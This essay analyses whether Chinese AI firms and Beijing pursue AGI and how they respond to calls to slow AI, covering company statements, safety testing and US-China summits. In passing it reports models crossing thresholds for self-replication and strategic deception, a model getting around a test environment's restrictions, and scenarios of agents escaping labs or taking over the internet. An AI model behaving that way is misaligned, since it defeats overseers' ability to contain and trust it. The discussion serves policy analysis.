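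Wu also has a commercial reason to make this argument, because Alibaba rents out computing power and superintelligence would require enormous amounts of it. The 380 billion yuan is a real commitment, but it would pay off even if customers only wanted more chatbots and coding agents. The speech is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba's managers believe in superintelligence, but better evidence that the head of one of China's most closely watched companies thought it safe to predict it in public.

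The timing of Zhipu's letter raises the same suspicion. Two days earlier, the company had raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares and promised to spend it by the end of 2027. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) interprets the letter as an explanation of where the money would go. Early investors had also just become free to sell their shares. Jiang's *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (2026) reports that Zhipu's shares held up on the Monday after the letter, while chip companies' shares fell.

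MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, wrote to his staff the day before Tang did, saying he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. That is a small sacrifice for someone with a large shareholding. He also promised to give long-serving staff some of his own shares, equal to 4 per cent of the company, over four years. Those shares were worth about HK$3.4 billion at the market value National Business Daily reported in *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光*. This promise is a serious commitment, but its purpose could be to keep good engineers as much as to achieve AGI.

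The evidence of sincere belief in AGI is strongest for Liang. He called AGI DeepSeek's destination in a 2024 interview, well before the company took outside money. He also seems to have passed up revenue. He told the investors that DeepSeek set its prices to recover its server costs in about ten months, although customers would use nearly as much at twice the price. He stayed out of video generation because he did not think it led to AGI, and said that discussing commercial strategy at any point in the previous three years would have been a waste of time.

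A founder who only wanted a high valuation would have had easier ways to get one than modesty. Modesty could still appeal to investors, though, and by July DeepSeek was seeking new money at a valuation of about $71 billion. An anonymous engineer at a large Chinese technology company, whom afraw interviewed in *Topology of "China AI"*, put Liang in a small group of younger founders driven by a mission and saw most founders in both countries as businesspeople looking for market opportunities.

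These companies still lack the computing power they want. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that it was 12 to 18 months behind the United States with a twentieth of the computing power. Kyle Chan's estimate of the lag that same month was shorter, at three to nine months. Liang reckoned that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and that even 50 billion yuan would not be enough to pay for it. He said the size of DeepSeek's models was based on what it could afford, not on what he thought was enough.

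Tencent has the same problem. Its managers said in November that newly tightened limits on advanced computing could delay its next model, according to 硅星人's *姚顺雨在混元的取舍* (2026). Chinese companies probably build smaller models because they lack resources, not because they do not want AGI.

### Intelligence from robots, or from software that improves itself

Many Chinese scientists describe a route to AGI that differs from the one popular in Silicon Valley. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, traces it through the statements of company founders, academics and the heads of state-backed laboratories. The route has roughly four parts:

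1. A model learns to handle images, sound and other signals as well as text.
2. It uses a world model to predict the result of an action.
3. It gets a body, usually a robot, and acts.
4. It compares the result with its prediction, updates itself and tries again.

Suppose a robot reaches for a wet glass. Its world model predicts that the glass will rise, but the glass slips. The robot has learned something about wet glass that it might not have found in any text, and it can use the error to improve its grip and its predictions. Supporters of this approach think enough such experience would produce intelligence as broad as a person's. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, describes three stages, in which first language models talk with people, then agents act in virtual worlds, and finally robots act in the physical world.

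Song-Chun Zhu's approach to AGI is to raise an artificial child in a simulated world. In an interview transcribed by Geopolitechs, he said the child, called Tong Tong, started in a small room with toys on a table. Researchers at his institute later gave her a three-bedroom flat, parents, grandparents and a younger brother, and then a kindergarten. She now lives in a virtual town, where one of her tasks was to find out who was responsible for a cat. She had to go back and forth between different people, a more abstract task than stacking blocks.

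In the Silicon Valley version, the loop runs inside a data centre. An AI writes code and runs experiments that lead to a better AI, which does the same work faster. The main limits are chips and the time experiments take. Qian expects a physical loop to be much slower, because it also has to wait for glasses to fall and for factories to build robots. She suggests that researchers in each country tend to expect AGI to come from what their country already has. China has a deep supply chain for robots but few advanced chips, while the United States has many advanced chips but a weaker supply chain for robots.

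Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who supports the physical route, briefed the Politburo at the study session on AI that Xi chaired in April 2025. By Qian's account, Zheng thinks AGI must be able to sense its surroundings, act, and adjust to objects and people, as well as process data. The official readout did not mention AGI, so it's unclear whether Zheng used the term that day. But if China's leaders have a picture of AGI, it may well be closer to a very capable robot than to software in a data centre, and a robot is much easier to fit into a plan for factories and elderly care.

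Qian's account describes the scientists better than it describes some of the leading companies, as the statements of 2026 show.

| Who | Main steps | Place of robots and the physical world | Place of AI improving itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | Learn from text, act with tools, improve itself | A source of the raw data needed for the last step | The last step, leading to superintelligence |
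| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Reasoning, agents, continual learning, singularity | After the singularity | At the singularity, before robots |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Long tasks, societies of agents, self-evolution | Not one of the four engines | Central |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua University | Talk with people, act in virtual worlds, act in the physical world | The final stage | Not a separate stage |
| Song-Chun Zhu, Beijing Institute for General AI | Grow up as a child does | Present from the start, in simulation | Learns from experience |

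Liang and Zhang both put robots last, but Zhang thinks AI needs the physical world to become truly intelligent. Liang thinks software will first learn to do everything people can, including developing its own successors. He also told the investors that world models had little to do with the upper limit of intelligence, and that handling images and sound mattered to consumers but was only a component. Qian had recognised that Chinese developers did not agree on a single path and that DeepSeek showed no clear interest in robots. But she described DeepSeek as focused on handling several kinds of data, which no longer fits what Liang says.

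Qian's warning about language has held up better. She argued that Chinese laboratories were already doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, without using the term. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and related the work to the government's targets for adopting AI. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither the institute nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) was describing a contest between the two countries to build self-improving AI.

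### How controllable they expect AGI to be

The physical route would probably be easier to supervise. A robot that learns from dropping glasses improves slowly and in view of the people around it. It makes many of its mistakes in one place, and its owner can switch it off. If AGI arrived this way, regulators would have years to write rules and test them on weaker machines, much as they have with driverless cars. An official who had heard mainly about this route could reasonably be calmer than an American researcher who expects most progress to happen in a data centre over a few months.

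But slow development doesn't make the finished machine obedient. Companies can copy what one robot has learned to every other robot, and a machine with hands can do some kinds of harm that a chatbot can't. Zhu's institute hopes its agents will learn values from human examples as they develop, but that may not make them obedient either, since many children learn values this way and later ignore their parents.

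Not all Chinese scientists who favour the physical route expect it to solve the problem of control. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Zhang Bo as saying that machines cannot become intelligent if people make them "completely obey human 'control'", and that they need some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he observed that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines were nearly as clever as humans, but had already lost it with very crude ones. This supports the second premise of the controllability argument, that AGI would be hard to control. Zhang concludes, however, that researchers need a better kind of AI that combines knowledge with learning from data, not that China should do without AI.

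Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, came closer to calling for restraint when he signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. In a later interview, he compared AI to a spear and said people should build stronger shields instead of blunting it. He has tended to expect AGI around 2045. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line that equal progress would make on a graph.

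The software route leaves less room for this patience. Tang says the purpose of Fully Self Training is to go faster than human engineers can, so any safeguard that relies on engineers checking each change would slow it down. He relies instead on a secure sandbox, on writing ethics and the law into the model's basic values, and on research into what happens inside the model. No published method can yet guarantee that any of these three safeguards will work on a system that rewrites itself. Tang does treat control as an unsolved problem, writing that work on superintelligence and on aligning it must advance together.

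### What laboratories do about severe risks

Chorzempa suggested that Chinese companies might spend little on this problem partly because they see themselves as fast followers and expect American laboratories to do the hard work on alignment and security, which they can then reuse. This strategy makes commercial sense while China is behind. It would fail if the American laboratories kept their methods secret, if the methods did not work, or if a Chinese company's models began improving themselves before anyone had solved the problem.

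Companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how much they do about safety. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. The tests suggest that someone at the company takes these risks seriously, but DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell what it found or whether any result would have stopped a release. DeepSeek also releases its models' weights publicly, so people who download them have to rely on tests whose results they cannot see.

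Zhipu has promised more. In Seoul in 2024, it committed to, among other things, publishing a safety framework by early 2025. It was not among the twelve companies that METR, an American evaluation group, listed in late 2025 as having published frontier safety policies. In his July 2026 letter, Tang promised resources on the order of 10 billion, presumably yuan, for interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. That would be roughly a third of what Zhipu had just raised, and spending even half of it should produce research that outsiders can easily see.

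The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most developed public system of risk thresholds. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines mark risks that it considers intolerable. In its first published tests, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line, though some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception. The laboratory published its methods, so other researchers could repeat the tests, but it cannot make a company stop at a red line.

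Some of the laboratory's other safety work is less impressive. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* judged that the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's attempt to build a model that was safe by design, did not clearly differ from ordinary training. The same essay found that Huang's academy had produced little safety research despite his warnings. The heads of both institutions talk about severe risks, but only the laboratory has a large research programme on them.

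### How the state has treated them

Chinese regulators are not publicly known to have stopped or punished a company for pursuing AGI. This is meaningful because they do not usually leave technology companies alone. In 2020 they halted Ant Group's listing. They later investigated the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing, fined it about $1.2 billion, and destroyed much of the private tutoring industry. Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, got into trouble for posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. According to Afra, Alibaba avoided grand visions of the future for years after the crackdown began. If the leadership had considered superintelligence a forbidden goal, Wu's speech would have been an obvious occasion to say so.

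The state has also given these founders recognition. DeepSeek was openly pursuing AGI when Liang met Li Qiang and then Xi in early 2025. But the other guests at Xi's meeting included Jack Ma and makers of cars, batteries, phones and robots, who were all economically important. The meetings show that pursuing AGI did not disqualify Liang from being invited, and they may have encouraged him, but they do not show that Xi wanted to reward him for pursuing it.

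DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in June 2026. Liang put in about 20 billion himself, and the national AI industry fund joined Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others, according to 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. A state fund therefore bought part of the company weeks after its founder had told potential investors that AGI was its only main goal. It is unclear how much the fund invested or whether its managers attended that meeting, but they almost certainly knew of the goal, which Liang had been announcing for years. The shareholding also gives the state a closer view of the company, which would help officials who wanted to supervise it.

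Officials have restricted the people who build advanced AI more than the work itself. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Governments restrict people's travel in this way when they think what those people know is valuable, whereas a government that wanted to discourage the work might have been glad to see some of them leave.

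In the summer of 2026, officials considered restricting the models too. They met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Mythos had added to the officials' concern. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) concluded that China, like the United States, now treated the most advanced AI as a critical national asset.

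Tang's letter came out a few days after the news of these talks. He wrote that real safety came from open sharing and oversight, and that no small group should be able to withdraw advanced AI from everyone else. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, noted that this was awkward because Tang's own government was considering the opposite. Tang was careful to say that AI must serve national strategy, and there is no sign that the letter got him into trouble.

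Chinese companies kept releasing powerful open-weight models. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and in August DeepSeek released the full version of V4 Pro, with about 1.6 trillion. In a September commentary for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, Zhou Li praised both, along with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had at first withheld. Zhou presented the three models as a joint breakthrough and contrasted China's openness with American companies' closed models. By then, Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a British test environment.

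These releases are hard to reconcile with a strong fear of uncontrollable AI, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government that expected the next model to escape human control would surely restrict open weights first. In the reported talks, officials worried about foreigners obtaining Chinese models, which is a reason to keep a powerful model in China but not to stop training it.

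### Why toleration is weaker evidence than promotion

A government can leave a company alone without spending anything or making a decision, so very different governments might do it. One that thought AGI was a fantasy would let Liang pursue it because he also produces cheap and useful models. One that secretly hoped he would succeed would let him continue too, as would one that planned to stop him as soon as he got close. An observer in 2026 would see the same thing in all three cases. Toleration is therefore evidence against the claim that Beijing already forbids AGI, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if a Chinese company were about to build it.

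Promoting AGI research has fewer possible explanations than tolerating it, because someone has to choose it over another use of the same money and defend the choice if it goes wrong. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is still ambiguous evidence of promotion. Liang sees products as by-products of his work on AGI, but the fund's managers may see his interest in AGI as a harmless eccentricity in a founder who makes good products. Public support for Zhu's institute is clearer evidence, because the institute exists to research general intelligence and has no popular chatbot to justify the expense.

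DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which it hopes to complete in 2027, could provide better evidence. The company would have to explain in its prospectus how it would use the money, and officials would have to approve the offering. If Liang repeats in the prospectus what he told investors in private, regulators will have to decide whether to let a company raise money from the Chinese public with AGI as its stated purpose.

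## How Beijing answers proposals to slow AI down

If China's leaders feared uncontrollable AI but felt unable to stop alone, they should welcome an agreement that made American laboratories stop too. Diplomacy is therefore a better test of the controllability argument than Beijing's toleration of companies like DeepSeek. In autumn 2026 the head of an American laboratory called for slowing AI down together with China, and Xi and Trump discussed AI at two summits. Beijing dismissed the call but agreed to talks and to a channel for warnings. Neither government mentioned a limit on how capable AI may become in its account of the summits.

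### Amodei's essay and the Chinese reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), he also wrote that pacing would require China's cooperation.

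In the same essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. The News International quotes his goal of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

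Two days later, when a journalist asked about the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times had already dismissed the essay in an editorial. In Stan's summary, Beijing called the plan a Cold War script.

Guo replied by complaining about hostility and, in the words that Castillo and Chan quote, did not address whether the most advanced AI should slow down. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it saw AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and had spent years narrowing the gap.

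Amodei's proposal is a flawed test of whether Beijing fears AI, because a Chinese leader who was terrified of AGI might still have rejected it. It came from a private company, and the US president did not support it. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The terms were also lopsided, since China was to cooperate on pacing while losing access to chips.

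But such a leader would probably have made a counter-offer. Beijing could have accepted the idea of pacing and demanded an end to the chip controls in return. Beijing would have risked little, because Trump was unlikely to agree, and his refusal would have put the blame for continuing on Washington. China has long used this approach with nuclear weapons, promising not to use them first and inviting other nuclear powers to promise the same. It made no similar public offer on AI.

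### The Washington summit

The two governments had been moving towards talks since Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, Guo announced that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, shortly before Xi's state visit, officials discussed AI during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

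Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and they expected tighter American controls to follow, according to Asia Times (2026). The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reported that Trump wrote on the day of the talks that super intelligence, his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He did not explain what he meant, but it does not sound like the start of a negotiation over limits.

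*China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (People's Daily, 2026) reproduces the Chinese government's list of eight results from the visit. Under the seventh, on AI, the two sides would establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

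According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House called the same body the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had chosen "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list does not use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The American name therefore does not show that Xi agreed to negotiate about superintelligence.

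Xi told Trump that their countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to keep AI under human control (Huang, 2026, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties*). By guarding against each other, he probably meant export controls, so even his appeal for cooperation included a request for fewer obstacles to Chinese AI. After the visit, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

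CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, which makes it the firmest result of the summit.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The mood was warm. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

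American officials described more agreement on AI than their hosts did. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the result as "minimum guardrails" and said the two men had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that both leaders agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI.

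The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor weapons. Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence, after drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and should keep AI under human control. In the Chinese text, Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*, 超级智能), his new term, while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence" (*rengong zhineng*, 人工智能).

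| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington:** name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| **Washington:** timing | "Next exchange" in November | A meeting by November |
| **Washington:** channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| **Shenzhen:** AI safety | More coordination; AI under human control | Agreement to work out joint safety measures |
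| **Shenzhen:** military AI | Not mentioned | Humans involved in military decisions |
| Limit on AI capability at either meeting | None | None |

The military commitment is plausible even without Chinese confirmation, because Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both commitments restrict a use of AI and leave each country free to build more capable systems, as China's domestic rules mostly do. The guardrails are harder to assess, because nobody has published any. Trump probably had something modest in mind, since he also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

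Xi was thus publicly calling for control while the American president warned against rules. Anyone who judges Beijing's sincerity by how it responds to limits has to take into account that Washington had not offered it any.

### Whether the Dialogue has met

China's commerce ministry called the September exchange the first dialogue on AI between China and the United States, although officials from the two countries had also met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The September exchange probably explains why the Chinese list calls the November meeting the "next" one.

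It is less clear whether the Dialogue agreed in Washington has held its own session. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. In early November Bessent said that the United States had begun work on a new round of talks. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported his remark as the start of the round itself. A week later the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the meeting as due that month, alongside a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

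The agenda for the talks is clearer than their date. Bessent expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. Abiri also suggested that the talks turn to what developers must do before releasing a system. Pre-release checks could limit capability if failing one blocked a release, but neither government has publicly proposed that.

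On the Chinese side, the most detailed account comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster. In Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations explains that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article sets out three subjects:

- **Grading risks.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
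- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI governance, and more countries would have a say.

The proposal on reporting is more demanding than the usual language about cooperation. Yuyuan Tantian wants both governments to be told immediately if a model escapes or gets out of control, and wants the promise to be more than verbal. This suggests that it takes loss of control seriously. Yet it assumes that laboratories will go on building models that might escape, and asks only for prompt reporting if one does.

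Even the channel is still mostly an idea, since the governments have not said who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what the other side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. For example, an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese server would look much like an American hacker. Beijing would want a warning in that case regardless of its views on AGI.

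### China's own international proposals

China's own proposals are better evidence of what Beijing wants than its responses to rivals' offers, because it controls what they contain. Premier Li Qiang presented the main one, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI. They call for more innovation, use in many industries, better digital infrastructure, shared data, common standards and help for developing countries.

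The plan's point on safety calls on countries to test and evaluate AI, manage it according to risk, share information about threats and respond to emergencies together. It also calls for research to make AI easier to explain and trace. Managing AI by risk could lead to limits on capability, but the plan doesn't define a level at which developers should stop or propose an inspector to check that they do.

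At the same conference, Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. China first described its aims as closer cooperation on innovation, a smaller gap in AI between rich and poor countries, and better coordination of governance. Its stated aims do not include slowing AI development. The organisation could still host negotiations on dangerous AI one day, and Beijing would find that easier to accept because China leads it.

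The intended members help to explain this. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Governments that have hardly begun to use AI want cheaper models, training and data centres. A proposal to slow frontier AI development would offer them little, and they might see it as a rich country's attempt to keep others out, which is how Beijing describes American chip controls.

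The *Qiushi* essay of November called for safety "red lines" but did not specify them. A red line against, say, AI that designs its own successor without supervision would limit capability and bind Chinese companies like Zhipu as well as American ones. As of early December, none of China's main international proposals included such a limit. A government that mainly feared AGI would surely have made it one of its first requests.

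### Reasons for saying no

Distrust of American motives is the most obvious explanation for Beijing's response to Amodei, and his essay gave officials good grounds for it, since he wants to maximise the lead of democracies over autocracies. But distrust cannot explain why Beijing's own plan, which Chinese officials wrote, contains no limits.

Resentment of export controls is a closely related obstacle. Some analysts quoted by The News International see the controls as a form of pacing that Washington already imposes on China alone. It is doubtful that this resentment is the main obstacle, or that relaxing the controls would make Beijing more open to limits, because Beijing declined to import most H200 chips even after Washington allowed it. The controls still matter as a grievance, and the new restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit will have confirmed what many officials already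 believed.

China's unwillingness to freeze a lag depends on the design of the agreement. Suppose that the best American models are six months ahead, which was roughly the middle of Kyle Chan's estimate in May. There are at least three possible deals:

1. **A freeze.** Everyone stops improving their models today. China stays six months behind for as long as the deal lasts.
2. **A ceiling.** Nobody may go beyond today's best American model. Chinese laboratories reach that level in about six months, and the lead disappears.
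3. **Pacing with chip controls.** American laboratories slow down somewhat, but a shortage of chips slows Chinese ones more. The lead grows.

Amodei's combination of measures was closest to pacing with chip controls, so a lagging country had strong reason to refuse it. But a ceiling would suit China well, because China would give up less than the United States and gain parity. It is therefore surprising that Beijing has not asked for one, if it believes that highly capable AI is dangerous. Beijing may doubt that anyone could verify a ceiling, expect Washington to refuse, or want to go further than a ceiling would allow.

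Confidence in state power better explains why Beijing accepted the incident channel but showed no interest in a slowdown. Su thought China's central control over infrastructure and business might leave it better placed than the United States to deal with an AI disaster. A government that believes it can shut down its own systems has little reason to limit them, but it cannot shut down a system in California, so it still needs a warning when one escapes.

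Outright disbelief in the danger is harder to reconcile with Xi's repeated calls for human control and with a domestic safety framework that discusses AI improving itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner said Amodei and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. Trump, by contrast, called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" that month. But many people in China probably doubt that the danger is near. The Straits Times reports that AI doomsday warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many there, and Kyle Chan finds that policymakers do not expect superintelligence soon. Officials could therefore believe that AI might one day escape control and still see no reason to slow down now.

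Distrust and the lag are enough to explain the reply to Amodei, but not why China's own proposals set no ceiling. The most likely additional explanations are a belief that the danger is distant and a belief that the state can handle it, though neither is consistent with the controllability argument.

### Chan's comparison with climate policy

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) suggests how these beliefs could change. China once treated climate change much as it now treats warnings about AI. It helped found the UN's climate science panel in 1988 and officially took the problem seriously, but it resisted binding commitments that might slow its growth. Power shortages were a more urgent worry, as peak demand often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s. Some Chinese commentators even described a "low-carbon conspiracy", in which the West was using the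 climate to hold China back.

Chan dates the change to the mid-to-late 2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what climate change would do to China, and in 2006 they reported that it was already threatening food supplies and fragile ecosystems. By 2011 clean technology was at the centre of the 12th Five-Year Plan, and public denial of climate change had faded, perhaps partly because of censorship. China now makes most of the world's solar panels and electric vehicles. Chan does not think energy security fully explains this, because China is trying to move away from coal even though it has plenty.

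He concludes that foreigners should help Chinese policymakers see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. He doesn't think policymakers need to believe in AGI first, since cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway agents are serious enough without it.

The argument that state media made against Amodei is almost the "low-carbon conspiracy" argument, with computing in place of carbon. The comparison also suggests what would show that Beijing was treating the danger as its own problem. Several ministries would jointly study how an escaped AI could damage Chinese power grids, banks or hospitals, and the leadership would publish the result. For now, the nearest equivalent is the advisory safety framework.

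However, the same history gives less reason to expect a slowdown. In June 2007, a year after the national assessment, President Hu Jintao was still telling other leaders that developed countries should cut emissions first and that developing countries should put economic development first. China's first national carbon target, set in 2009, was to emit less per unit of economic output, so total emissions could keep rising, and they did. Beijing acted on the climate mainly by building a new industry, and it put off absolute limits. A similar change of mind about AI would probably produce a large Chinese market in safety testing and monitoring while the models kept improving.

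Clean technology also brought economic returns that restraint on AI would not. Solar panels reduce fuel imports and can be sold abroad, whereas cancelling a training run produces nothing to sell and leaves China weaker if other countries carry on. Companies could sell tools for keeping AI under control, so safety could become a domestic interest, but slowing down would still need another justification.

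The greatest difference is time. China took more than twenty years to get from the founding of the climate panel to the 12th Five-Year Plan, and the damage from droughts and floods built up gradually enough for officials to study it. Amodei warned about the next six to twelve months. Even if he was wrong by a factor of ten, Beijing would have to change its mind much faster about AI than it did about the climate.
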